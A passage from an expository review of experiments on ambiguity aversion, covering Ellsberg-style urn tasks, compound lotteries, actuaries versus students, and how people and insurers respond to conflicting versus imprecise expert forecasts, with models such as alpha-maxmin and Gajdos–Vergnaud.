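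These averages aren't enough to decide between the two views. A large minority of people made choices that might fit exact probabilities, but it is hard to tell who those people are from only one or two choices each. A better test needs many choices from the same person.

### Fifty choices from each person

In 2014 David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv published an experiment in which 154 subjects each made 50 investment decisions. Dembo and colleagues later reanalysed the data with a method that doesn't assume any particular utility function.

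The task turns Ellsberg's three-colour urn into three priced assets, exactly one of which pays off. One asset has a known 1/3 chance of paying, and the other two share the remaining 2/3 in a proportion the subjects don't know. In each round the computer sets new prices, and the subject spends a fixed budget on any mix of the three. A subject who holds equal amounts of the two unknown assets gets the same payoff whichever of them pays, but gives up the chance to buy more of the cheaper one. One subject did this in nearly every round, whatever the prices. Another spent the same amount on each of the three assets, which is what an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would do if they thought all three were equally likely to pay.

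Only 20 of the 154 subjects made all 50 decisions without a contradiction, so Dembo and colleagues measure how serious the contradictions are. Suppose a subject with 100 to spend buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost 95. Later, at other prices, she buys B when A would have cost 92. The first purchase suggests that she prefers A to B, and the second suggests the opposite. If her budget had been just under 95 both times, she couldn't have afforded B in the first round, and the contradiction would disappear. Her consistency score is therefore 0.95, meaning that she wasted up to 5% of her budget through inconsistency.

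Dembo and colleagues calculate this score under several increasingly strict requirements. The loosest is that some fixed ranking of portfolios could explain the subject's purchases. The next is that the ranking must also treat the two unknown assets alike and be consistent with what the subject knows about the odds, so that a 2/3 chance of the larger of two payoffs ranks above a 1/3 chance of it. Multiple-prior models, including maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model, all satisfy this second requirement if they treat the unknown assets alike, so the score under it is an upper bound on the score for any of them.

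A stricter requirement is that the choices fit a single probability. The ranking must then treat all three assets alike, as it would if the person gave each a 1/3 chance and cared only about the odds of each payoff. The strictest requirement is that the choices maximize expected utility with those same chances.

They also test one specific ambiguity model, which they call the *kinked* model:

*V* = ⅔·α·*u*(smaller) + ⅓·*u*(known) + ⅔·(1 − α)·*u*(larger)

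Here "known" is the payoff if the known asset pays off, and "smaller" and "larger" are the smaller and larger of the payoffs from the two unknown assets. An alpha-maxmin agent follows this formula if she considers every division of the 2/3 probability between the unknown assets possible. With α = ½, the formula is the same as expected utility. With a higher α, she gives extra weight to whichever unknown asset she holds less of. Which asset that is depends on the prices, so her weights can't come from a single probability distribution.

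The table gives the share of subjects who score above each level.

| Model | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Single probability | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Kinked | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Single probability or kinked, whichever fits the subject better | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Multiple-prior upper bound | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

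Dembo and colleagues score each subject's 50 choices separately. The kinked model fits 66 subjects better than a single probability does, a single probability fits 69 better, and the two fit the other 19 equally well. The result for the 66 is evidence for ambiguity within people, because it can't come from pooling people who hold different exact beliefs.

The near-even split is also evidence that people differ in how they deal with not knowing the odds, whereas the population view says they differ in the exact probabilities they hold. Dembo and colleagues tried every way of dividing the 2/3 chance between the unknown assets, and found that an equal division fitted about as well as any, both on average and for individual subjects. So the people whose choices fit a single probability mostly fit the same one. The design may have encouraged this, since it gave nobody a reason to think one unknown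 asset more likely than the other. People have more reason to hold different exact beliefs about a company or an election.

Most of the ambiguity aversion was mild. The best-fitting α was usually between 0.45 and 0.6, and below 0.65 for nearly everyone. An agent with α = 0.6 behaves like a maxmin agent who thinks each unknown asset has between about a 27% and a 40% chance of paying off. When Dembo and colleagues replaced expected utility with the better of the two simple models, the average subject's score rose by 0.038, and the scores of more than a quarter of subjects rose by more than 0.05.

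Dembo and colleagues had run the same task with 168 other subjects, who knew that all three chances were 1/3. The two groups had very similar scores for both expected utility and a single probability. This fits awkwardly with the other results, because if not knowing the odds drives many people away from a single probability, the group that didn't know them should have scored lower. The evidence for ambiguity therefore depends on how much the scores rise under the looser multiple-prior requirement, which Dembo and colleagues applied only to the group facing unknown odds. Some rise is inevitable, because more patterns of choice satisfy a looser requirement.

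They try to rule this out by simulating subjects who choose at random but have similar single-probability scores. The looser requirement raised the real subjects' scores more than the simulated subjects' scores. The real subjects also evened out their holdings of the two unknown assets more than their holdings of one known and one unknown asset, as people who dislike ambiguity would. Both results are good reasons to think the ambiguity is real. A more direct check would be to apply the looser requirement to the subjects who knew the odds, arbitrarily labelling two of their assets "unknown", and see whether their scores rise as much.

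The differences between subjects are more than noise. For 80 subjects, moving from expected utility to the multiple-prior bound produced a gain larger than the remaining shortfall from perfect consistency, and for the other 74 the gain was smaller. Dembo and colleagues repeated the comparison on random halves of each subject's choices, and the difference between the gain and the shortfall was statistically significant for all but 14 people. But each subject made all 50 choices in one experiment, so these data can't show whether someone who avoids ambiguity today will still avoid it next month. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset that could help, since some of its participants came back for as many as four sessions.

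### Giving people different information

Ahn and his co-authors told all their subjects the same thing about the odds, but Cubitt and colleagues deliberately gave theirs different information. Their ambiguous bag would hold either 7 orange balls and 3 blue ones or the reverse, depending on whether a hidden ball from a second bag was numbered 1 or 2. Nobody knew how many of the 12 balls in the second bag had each number, but each subject had partial information.

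A subject might think there was a 60% chance that the bag would be mostly orange. The overall chance of drawing orange would then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. If she valued a bet on orange less than a bet with a known 54% chance, the difference in value was her *ambiguity premium*. Cubitt and colleagues estimated each subject's second-order belief and ambiguity premium from the values the subject gave to several bets. Both varied a lot between subjects, and on average the ambiguity premium was about as large as the premium for ordinary risk.

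People can have different beliefs and also be unsure of them. Either view misses this if it considers only one source of variation. The experiment by Cubitt and colleagues is weaker evidence about which model is right, because they assumed the smooth model to separate belief from attitude and partly created the differences in belief themselves.

### Paying for one choice out of many

Ahn and his co-authors paid each subject for one of their 50 rounds, picked at random. Like Raiffa's coin, this random payment can remove the ambiguity for subjects who consider all their decisions together.

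Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li found that random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in an Ellsberg experiment, and that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their decisions in this way. This bias makes ambiguity-averse people look as if they had exact probabilities, so some older experiments may have understated how common ambiguity aversion is.

Dembo and colleagues argue that this matters much less for the investment task. Subjects saw the rounds one at a time and couldn't foresee the prices, so hedging across all 50 would have been very hard. They could more easily hedge within a single round by buying equal amounts of the two unknown assets, which shows up in the data as ambiguity aversion.

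### Multiplying out the odds

People who avoid the unknown urn may dislike unknown odds, or they may be bad at combining odds. Halevy investigated the second possibility in a 2007 experiment with four urns. One had known odds and one had unknown odds. A lottery with known odds decided the composition of each of the other two, so a careful subject could work out that the overall chance of winning was 50%. The subjects who valued the unknown urn less than the known one were mostly the same people who undervalued these compound lotteries. Subjects who worked out the 50% correctly were mostly indifferent to ambiguity. Halevy concluded that failing to combine the odds correctly was the underlying cause of the Ellsberg paradox.

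Other researchers have since found the same link among students and in a representative sample of the US population. If Halevy is right, ambiguity aversion begins to look like an arithmetic mistake, and economists would have little reason to recommend ambiguity models to people making decisions. This wouldn't support the population view, though, because a person's confusion about a chance of a chance doesn't depend on what other people believe.

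Testing people who are good at arithmetic is one way to find out whether arithmetic is the problem. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti's *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* compared 84 professionals, recruited at the 2018 International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin, with 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy. Each person valued six bets on the colour of a card. The table shows how much less people valued each bet, on average, than a bet on a deck known to be half red and half black. Each difference is a percentage of the value the person gave to whichever of the two bets they preferred.

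| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, each with a known 50% chance | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, each with a known 50% chance | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| All red or all black, with unknown chances | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, with unknown chances | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Unknown proportions of red and black | 19.0% | 19.1% |

The students marked down the compound lottery in the second row by 13.6%, while the actuaries barely marked it down. But both groups marked down Ellsberg's deck, in the last row, by 19%. Among the students, those who disliked the compound lottery more also tended to dislike Ellsberg's deck more, with a correlation of 0.475. Among the actuaries, the correlation was 0.109 and not statistically significant.

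The clearest evidence comes from the simplest decks, which are either all red or all black. They require no multiplication, since the only uncertainty is the deck's colour. The actuaries treated such a deck like an ordinary half-and-half one when they knew the chances were even, but valued it 12% lower when they didn't know the chances. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion in both groups is mainly a specific response to unknown probabilities, and that trouble with complex odds contributes only among the students.

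The two groups also differed in age, education and work experience, so we can't be sure that training explains the contrast. The researchers offered larger prizes to the actuaries but paid only one in ten of them. These differences do not account for the 19% figure.

The 19% lower valuation of the unknown deck is also hard to reconcile with the population view. Subjects chose their own winning colour, so anyone with an exact belief should have valued the unknown deck at least as highly as the known one. Ties can't explain the gap either, since a person who is indifferent between the decks has no reason to value one below the other.

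### Who filled the urn

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested that people avoid the unknown urn out of habit, because in ordinary life the person offering a bet often knows more than they do. In most experiments the experimenter does know more, having filled the urn. In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) let the participants determine its contents instead. Each participant sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to all the others. Participants could then bet on a fair coin or on the symbols the others had sent.

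In the first version, a bet on a symbol won if most of the others had sent that symbol. The 418 participants took part in 16 sessions, and bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin in 14 of them. Chen didn't pay for winning bets in this version, but paid €4 for each in a second version with five sessions. There, a bet on a symbol won if the computer drew that symbol at random from those the others had sent. People again leaned towards the symbols, the reverse of the usual preference for known odds.

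The population view predicts this result because participants could choose which symbol to bet on. Someone who is sure that 60% of the others sent a heart will bet on hearts over a coin. But the design changed more than which participants had which information, because people have some idea of what others will pick. In the first version, they tended to bet on the symbol they themselves had sent. In the second, people who thought that one symbol was much more common were more likely to bet on the symbols rather than the coin, though Chen asked for these beliefs only after the bet and didn't reward accuracy.

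Chen accepts that participants may have been slightly averse to ambiguity and still bet on the symbols because the odds seemed good. A cautious person like Clara would bet on a heart if she thought that between 52% and 70% of the others had sent one, because even 52% is better than a coin's 50%. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the participants had exact beliefs.

Other attempts to remove the informed party have had mixed results. Oechssler and Roomets used a mechanical device to fill their urn. Balls bounced down a slope between nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing what they were for. Most subjects were still ambiguity averse, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that the instructions described the device as a way of making the contents unpredictable, which may have discouraged subjects from choosing that urn. When Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker had fellow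 subjects fill the urn, they found no ambiguity aversion. So whether subjects feel able to guess the choices of the people who determine the contents may matter more than whether anyone knows more than they do. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation were complete, ambiguity aversion should have disappeared with the mechanical urn too.

In *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (2015), Adam Dominiak and Peter Duersch at the University of Heidelberg varied the incentives of the person filling the urn. The urn held 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow. In one version, another subject chose the mix of black and yellow and earned whatever the bettor won. In a second version, the other subject started with €12 and lost whatever the bettor won. In a standard version, the experimenter filled the urn without saying how.

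Each bettor made Ellsberg's two choices, and both counted for money. Taking the known odds both times wins an average of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 prize, however the other player fills the urn. A bettor who hopes for plenty of black balls can instead choose "black" and then "black or yellow", which wins an average of 4/3 prizes if all 20 balls are black, but only 2/3 of a prize if none are. Favouring a colour is risky against an opponent, who can leave that colour out, but makes sense with a friendly partner, since both players gain if they settle on the same colour.

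The 104 bettors responded roughly as this reasoning suggests. With a friendly partner, 22.6% took the known odds both times, compared with 48.5% against an opponent and 57.5% in the standard version. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Dominiak and Duersch infer that many people treat an ordinary Ellsberg experiment as a game against the experimenter.

A maxmin agent has no reason to respond to the other player's incentives, because she has the same information about the urn in every version. Few people took the unknown odds twice in any version. If people looked at the worst case when they faced an opponent and the best case when they had a friend, they would have switched from taking the known odds twice to taking the unknown odds twice. Instead, with a friendly partner, more people made a pair of choices that favoured one colour, which is consistent with assigning exact probabilities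 to the colours.

This supports the population view only a little, because a person who fears that an opponent will respond to her bets doesn't have one belief about the urn that holds whichever bets she makes. Game theory doesn't explain everyone's choices either. Against an opponent, 45.5% still favoured one colour, although no equilibrium in which both players make definite choices predicts this. Dominiak and Duersch think that these people probably ignored the opponent and acted on exact beliefs. More than a fifth of bettors took the known odds twice even when the person filling the urn wanted them to win, so suspicion can't fully explain that choice.

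### When the unknown urn can only help

In all the experiments so far, someone who avoids the unknown urn could say that its odds might have been worse. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, remove this excuse by changing how the player wins. The player draws two balls from the same urn, returning the first before drawing the second, and wins $3 if they match. If *p* is the proportion of red balls, the chance of a match is

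*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)²

The known urn, with half of each colour, gives exactly a 50% chance of winning. The unknown urn gives at least a 50% chance whatever it contains. For example, the chance is 52% if it has 60 red balls and 40 blue.

Jabarian and Lazarus asked 708 people, chosen to match the US population in age and gender, what each bet was worth to them. They asked about each bet twice and averaged the answers. 44.6% of people valued the known urn more. On average, people valued the known urn at $1.10 and the unknown one at $1.01. Some of the 44.6% must be noise, since people often give slightly different answers to the same question, but noise alone would be very unlikely to produce such a large gap between the averages.

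Neither view can easily explain a preference for the known urn. Anna, who is sure that the unknown urn is 40% red, believes it gives her a 52% chance of winning, so she should choose it. A maxmin agent judges the unknown urn by its worst case, which is a 50% chance, and so never strictly prefers the known urn. An agent who follows the smooth model prefers the unknown urn, because some of its possible compositions give better odds than the known urn and none give worse.

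Jabarian and Lazarus tested whether people avoid the unknown urn because they don't see that an uneven mix of colors makes a match more likely. They had 179 of the participants also value the two-ball bet with some information about the urn's contents. On average, they valued it at $0.99 if the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100, $1.32 for between 60 and 100, and $2.08 for between 95 and 100. Of the 179, 147 ranked these three bets correctly, so most seem to have understood the advantage of an uneven mix, at least when the question drew attention to it. Yet this group avoided the fully unknown urn about as much as everyone else did. There was also no sign that people thought someone was changing the balls between draws to make them lose.

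Jabarian and Lazarus couldn't rule out that people thought the second draw came from a freshly filled urn. But that mistake would make the two urns about equally good, so it wouldn't give anyone a reason to pay more for the known one. They conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, not only the bad outcomes it might bring.

Yang and Yao used a similar idea in 2017. Their subjects chose between an urn with an even mix of red and white balls and an urn with an unknown mix. They drew two balls from the chosen urn and won one prize if the first was white and another if the second was red. Both urns give the same average winnings, but the winnings vary most with an even mix, so a subject who dislikes risk should choose the unknown urn. Between 27% and 52% of subjects, depending on the version, went against this prediction.

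Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang get a similar result with bets on a single ball, a setup closer to Ellsberg's original. Their known urn has 49 white balls and 51 red, and the unknown urn has 100 balls, each green or yellow. The player can bet on white, green or yellow. Before the bet takes effect, the experimenter draws two sample balls from the unknown urn, putting each one back after drawing it. The player decides in advance what to bet on after each possible sample: two greens, two yellows, green then yellow, or yellow then green.

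Nobody with an exact belief should bet on white, because white has a 49% chance and at least one of green and yellow must have a chance of 50% or more. A mixed sample also removes the usual reason for caution, because the player can use the order of the draws like Raiffa's coin. The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so a player who plans to bet on green after green-then-yellow, and on yellow after yellow-then-green, has a 50% chance of winning when the sample is mixed.

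Of the 27 subjects, 17 planned to bet on white after either mixed sample. Their plans, and that of one other subject, were worse than some alternative for nearly every composition of the urn. The nine subjects outside this group of 18 chose plans that fit an exact probability. The most common plan, chosen by 13 people, was to bet on green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white otherwise. These 13 learned sensibly from a clear sample and went back to the known urn after a mixed one.

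Kuzmics and colleagues call a model of ambiguity *classical* if a person in it never picks an option that is worse in every state than another one on offer. Classical models include maxmin, Choquet expected utility, the smooth model and Bewley's model, and none of them is consistent with the 18 subjects' plans. The subjects chose their whole plan before seeing any ball, so a change of mind partway through can't explain their choices. They may have judged each bet separately and ignored how the two mixed samples balance out. Raiffa's coin gives no protection under this toss-by-toss calculation, which is consistent with some less standard models.

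With only 27 subjects, the true share could be from about 46% to 83%. The task is also more complicated than Ellsberg's, but the subjects seem to have approached it in much the same way as his. When the researchers asked what they would have chosen without any sample, 15 of the 17 who bet on white after mixed samples said white, compared with two of the nine whose plans fit an exact probability. The same preference therefore probably led to both choices, and if so, the classical models don't fully explain Ellsberg's original result either.

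It is less clear how firmly people hold this preference. Jabarian and Lazarus report that in a related experiment by Kuzmics and co-authors, circulated in 2020, fewer people made such choices after watching videos that explained the problem.

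## Experiments that compare disagreeing experts with shared imprecision

Suppose a player hears from two advisers before betting on the unknown urn. Both might say that the chance of red is between 30% and 70%, or one might say it is exactly 30% and the other exactly 70%. Researchers call the first case *imprecision* and the second *conflict*. The range is the same in both cases, but it comes from each adviser's own uncertainty in the first and from disagreement between the advisers in the second.

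Comparing disagreeing experts with experts who share an imprecise estimate is the most direct test of whether people treat disagreement between people as they treat uncertainty within one person. A player who cares only about the range of probabilities will value the bet equally in both cases, and an economist can then model a divided panel as one unsure person. If the player values the two cases differently, that model loses information.

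The single-agent models don't all predict the same result. A maxmin or alpha-maxmin player who adopts the advisers' range considers only its two ends, so she values a bet the same whether the advisers disagree or share an imprecise forecast. In the smooth model, the middle of the range matters too. With the square-root curve from earlier, a bet of 100 on red is worth about 49.3 to a player who spreads her second-order belief evenly from 30% to 70%, but 47.9 if she puts half of it on each end. Ordinary ambiguity aversion could therefore produce a mild preference for shared imprecision, without any special dislike of disagreement between experts.

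### What insurers charge

The psychologist Michael Smithson proposed that people dislike disagreement between sources. In *Conflict aversion* (1999), he reported three studies in which people generally preferred vague messages from two agreeing sources to conflicting messages from two equally believable sources, even when the messages were equally informative.

Insurers suit a numerical test because they regularly buy estimates from outside experts and turn them into prices. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. The actuaries set higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known, and higher premiums when experts disagreed than when they shared an imprecise estimate.

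Four years later, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues put similar questions to 80 US insurers, most of them actuaries (*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, 2011). The insurers imagined covering 1,000 homes against a disaster that would cost $100,000 per damaged home, and two risk-modelling firms gave them the yearly probability of damage. Each insurer priced one fire policy, one flood policy and one hurricane policy, with a different kind of advice for each. The premiums were hypothetical and left out administrative costs. The table gives the geometric mean premium for a one-year policy.

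| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Insurers charged 8.5% more for flood cover and 13.9% more for hurricane cover under conflict than under imprecision, but neither difference was statistically significant, and nor was the 4.5% difference across all hazards. The only significant differences were for fire cover, where insurers charged about 8% less under conflict (p = 0.049), and 29% less on a 20-year policy (p = 0.013). But each cell of the table has only 25 to 29 people, and a standard correction for comparing three hazards and two policy lengths would leave neither fire result significant. The American data therefore don't confirm the French finding, but they are too limited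 to refute it.

These results are also weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than they look. An insurer who averages 0.5% and 2% gets 1.25%, which makes the expected claim 25% larger than at an agreed 1%. Premiums rose by 25% for imprecision and 30% for conflict, so averaging could account for most of the rise. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but subtracted an expected claim of $1,125 when the right figure is $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin over the expected claim is $632 when the firms agree on 1%, $857 under imprecision and $823 under conflict. Insurers still show some extra caution, but the margin is no longer higher under conflict than under imprecision, because a few very high premiums carry more weight in an ordinary average than in a geometric one.

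### Good odds, bad odds and certain experts

Smithson had already found that the preference depends on whether the outcome is good or bad and how likely it is. People clearly avoided conflict when the outcome was good but split almost evenly when it was bad. They preferred conflict if a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely.

Experimenters in Paris asked 61 engineering students to imagine a roughly 10% chance of losing €1,000, and worked out the sure loss that each student found equally bad. The average was €146 when both experts said exactly 10%, €221 when both said 0% to 20%, and €102 when one said 0% and the other said 20%. When the loss was likely, the students treated it as more probable if one expert said 80% and the other 100% than if both said 80% to 100%. They therefore preferred conflict when the loss was unlikely and imprecision when it was likely, the reverse of Smithson's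 result for bad outcomes.

The Paris design has a feature that may explain this. With a midpoint of 10% and a spread of 10 points either way, one of the conflicting experts is certain that the loss won't happen. Anyone who believes that expert should ignore the other expert's 20%. With a midpoint of 90%, one expert is certain that the loss will happen. Giving extra weight to whoever claims certainty is a reasonable way to form a single probability and doesn't require any attitude to ambiguity. (It also gives advisers a reason to exaggerate their certainty.) A follow-up with 61 students in Rotterdam weakly supports this reading. When the experts conflicted around a midpoint of 90%, the students' best estimates of the probability averaged 91%. In both cities the losses were hypothetical and everyone got a flat fee.

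In May 2020, 805 Australians each compared two imaginary treatments for COVID-19. For one treatment, two medical experiments agreed that it would cure 50% of patients. For the other, either both experiments gave a range of 35% to 65%, or one gave 35% and the other 65%. People preferred the treatment with the agreed 50% cure rate, and preferred it more strongly when the results for the other treatment conflicted (p = 0.021). They also trusted conflicting experiments less. When the researchers gave the share of patients who would stay ill instead of the share cured, people still avoided the treatment with conflicting results, but no longer significantly avoided the one with the range. This is the best evidence for Smithson's hypothesis from a large sample, though participants never chose directly between conflict and imprecision, and their choices were hypothetical.

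### Which experts to hire

Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, did offer that choice. They asked 470 North American adults to act as the curator of a gallery with room for only one of two collections of 20 artworks. A different pair of experts had checked each collection for forgeries. Both experts in one pair might say between 8 and 12 works were genuine, while those in another might disagree, one saying 8 and the other 12. Participants chose which pair to hire in future and which collection to hang, and the two choices matched about 92% of the time.

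Given summaries like these, participants chose the imprecise pair over the conflicting pair 65% of the time. When they saw both experts' verdicts on every work, the figure fell to 57%. They disliked not having a clear answer far more than they disliked conflict. In the summarised version, they chose a pair that agreed on an exact number over the imprecise pair 84% of the time and over the conflicting pair 82% of the time. Conflict therefore did no worse than imprecision when participants compared each with exact agreement, and the preference for imprecision appeared only when they compared the two directly.

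In a second experiment, Smithson and colleagues had another 556 adults compare weather-forecasting companies. Some companies occasionally announced that they could give no clear forecast, and others that their models disagreed. The odds of preferring the first kind were about 4.4 to 1. After people saw what the weather had actually been, the odds of judging the first kind more accurate were about 6.8 to 1, although both kinds had the same numbers of clear forecasts, unclear forecasts and sunny days. This bias isn't quite about disagreement between people, because the conflicting models belonged to one company. Participants may have taken the disagreement as a sign of bad models. In both experiments, all participants received a fixed payment, so they had no financial incentive to answer well.

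### With real money

In *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they made choices for money. A deck held 100 cards of three types, and the participant could either take $3 or guess the type of the next card and win $10 if right. Participants always knew the number of cards of the first type. Under imprecision, they knew only the total for the other two types. Under conflict, two sources gave reversed counts for those types, such as two and four from one source and four and two from the other. In a third condition, participants knew the numbers of both types, which were equal.

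The 32 people in the analysis each faced 32 decks per condition. They liked imprecision and disliked conflict, betting on one of the two less certain types an average of 8.6 times under imprecision and 4.4 times under conflict, compared with 5.4 times when the numbers were known.

If the two types total six cards, imprecision allows zero to six of each, while the conflicting counts run only from two to four. This difference in range can't explain the result, because someone who cares only about the range would treat the conflicting counts as a milder form of imprecision. The number of bets should then be between 5.4 and 8.6, but it was below 5.4.

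The result also fits poorly with the population view. Participants could choose which of the two types to bet on, so anyone with an exact hunch about the split had a reason to bet more often than when the numbers were equal. They did bet more often under imprecision, but they bet less often under conflict, even though they had the same choice. Pushkarskaya and colleagues suggest other reasons why participants liked imprecision. The chances of winning were low, which tends to weaken ambiguity aversion, and the imprecise decks may have looked good compared with the conflicting ones.

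Pushkarskaya and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's attitudes to imprecision and their attitudes to conflict, and different brain regions tracked each attitude. They conclude that people process imprecision and conflict differently. But the estimated correlation was 0.29 in only 30 people (after removing two outliers), which is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The brain results depend on even smaller groups, because the researchers split the sample in half to check each finding. The difference in average betting is much better evidence than the correlation or the brain results.

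### A separate parameter for conflict

If people have separate attitudes to disagreement and imprecision, a model needs a parameter for each. *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* (Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2009) presents such a model, designed to allow for what Smithson found with students and verbal messages and what Cabantous found with actuaries and percentages. The decision maker in the model works in two steps.

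In the first step, she takes each expert's reported set of probabilities, shrinks it according to how little imprecision bothers her, and values the act by the worst case in what is left. In the second, she averages the two valuations, but considers several possible weightings and uses the least favourable. With *P* and *Q* for the experts' reports, φ for the shrinking and Π for the set of weightings, the value is

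*V*(*f*, *P*, *Q*) = min over π in Π of [ π · min over *p* in φ(*P*) of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + (1 − π) · min over *p* in φ(*Q*) of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] ]

The second step has the same form as the rule for a chair who isn't sure how to weight her experts. But this decision maker applies her own caution to the experts' information, whereas the chair adopted valuations that already included the experts' caution.

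The model is simple when there are only two states, such as red and black, and she treats them alike. She then shrinks each range around its midpoint to a fraction θ of its width, and lets the weight on either expert vary between (1 − α)/2 and (1 + α)/2. Both parameters run from 0 to 1. A higher θ means more aversion to imprecision, and a higher α means more aversion to conflict. The table shows the value of a bet of 100 on red, with θ = 0.3 and α = 0.5 in the last column.

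| What the two experts say | Value of the bet | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 30% to 70% | 50 − 20θ | 44 |
| 30%, and 70% | 50 − 20α | 40 |
| 30% to 40%, and 60% to 70% | 50 − 15α − 5θ | 41 |
| 30% to 70%, and 40% to 60% | 50 − 15θ − 5αθ | 44.75 |

Conflict is worse than imprecision exactly when α is larger than θ. In the third row, the experts disagree and each is also a little imprecise. In the fourth row, the experts' ranges have the same midpoint and differ only in how imprecise they are.

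Most of the axioms behind the formula are adapted from maxmin. Under the new one, the decision maker never minds if two experts move equally far towards each other, for example from 30% and 70% to 40% and 60%. This includes the case where the experts swap opinions completely, so she has to treat them as equally reliable.

Governments and companies often merge their experts' reports into a single range before anyone decides what to do. Gajdos and Vergnaud show how this can lose information. To the decision maker in the example, two experts who say 30% and 70% are as bad as two who agree on a range of about 17% to 83%, which extends beyond both estimates. If one expert says 0% and the other says 100%, the bet is worth 25. If both agree on a range of 0% to 100%, it is worth 35, so no merged range lowers the bet's value as much as the disagreement does. A merged range can always match the effect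 of disagreement only if θ is at least as large as α, which is not true of the people Smithson and Cabantous described.

But the model can't fit the Paris choices. For a loss, the worst case is the highest probability, so experts who say 0% and 20% should seem at least as bad as a known 10%, whatever α is, but the students' average match was 6%. When the experts agreed on a range of 80% to 100%, the match should have been at least 90%, but it was 86%. With any fixed pair of parameters, the model can't predict caution at one end of the scale and hopefulness at the other.

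### What people infer from disagreement

People may avoid conflict because it makes them doubt the experts. Two different exact figures can't both be right, so at least one expert has made a mistake, whereas a shared range could be correct. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025) describes this doubt about the sources as a second layer on top of doubt about the facts. Smithson's participants found conflicting sources less credible. Smithson also suggested a social motive, since a person who hears two conflicting opinions has to disagree with somebody.

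Cabantous and colleagues asked their insurers about the experts as well as the premium. For fire, all of the insurers thought the two modelling firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, compared with 79% under imprecision and 60% under conflict. Some thought that at least one firm had done poor work: 15% under agreement, 17% under imprecision and 44% under conflict. For floods and hurricanes, the kind of advice made no significant difference to these judgements. The difference between hazards makes sense, since insurers have plenty of records on house fires and expect competent firms to reach the same figure. For hurricanes, about half of the insurers found it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact number.

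But fire was the one hazard where insurers charged less for conflict than for imprecision. If doubts about competence drove conflict aversion, the effect on premiums should have been largest for fire. Perhaps the insurers felt able to judge which firm was wrong and sided with the lower figure, though the questionnaire didn't cover this. Similarly, in Smithson's results, the preference for imprecision appeared or disappeared depending on the stakes, while the credibility ratings stayed the same. People clearly infer something about experts who disagree, but that inference alone doesn't predict what they choose.

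Agreement between experts isn't always reassuring, because they may have used the same model. If two firms both estimate 0.5% to 2% from the same model, the second report adds almost nothing. Two firms that disagree may have used different evidence, and a client who could combine that evidence might learn more than from either firm alone. The insurers didn't know whether the firms shared data. An experimenter could vary whether the agreeing experts had worked independently, and tell participants which was the case.

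Pessimism is another possible explanation, since a person who hears 8 and 12 might settle on 8 to be safe. When Smithson and colleagues asked for best estimates of the number of genuine artworks, many people chose the bottom of the range, but about as often under imprecision as under conflict (30% and 34% of estimates with summaries, 49% and 44% with a verdict on each work). Pessimism therefore helps explain why people prefer exact agreement to both, but not why they prefer imprecision to conflict.

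### Exact beliefs about uncertain advice

All these experiments measure how one listener responds to other people's beliefs. They show that disagreement between people with exact beliefs can make a third person cautious, but they don't show whether that person's own belief is exact. An insurer who hears 0.5% and 2% may decide that the second firm is more careful, put the chance at exactly 1.7%, and charge $1,700. Another insurer may be unable to choose between the figures and charge $1,700 to be safe. Only the opposite bet, a policy that pays if the house doesn't burn down, would distinguish the two insurers, and insurers don't normally sell such policies.

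The Australian experiment did not include the other side. Some people read about cures and others about continuing illness, but a patient wants to be cured in both cases. Someone who thinks that the disputed treatment cures exactly 45% of patients will therefore reject it whichever description they read.

For the artworks, people stated their estimates before choosing, which allows a partial check on whether different estimates explain the choices. They can't be the whole explanation, because even when somebody gave the same estimate for both collections, the odds were about 9 to 1 in favour of experts who agreed on an exact number over imprecise ones, and about 2.7 to 1 in favour of imprecise experts over conflicting ones. However, people with equal estimates may have broken the tie by picking the experts who seemed easier to work with.

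A stricter experiment would adapt the two-colour urn test. Each person would be able to bet both for and against the disputed event, with the alternative of betting on an event with agreed odds of slightly less than even.

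## Surveys of how ambiguity attitudes vary between people

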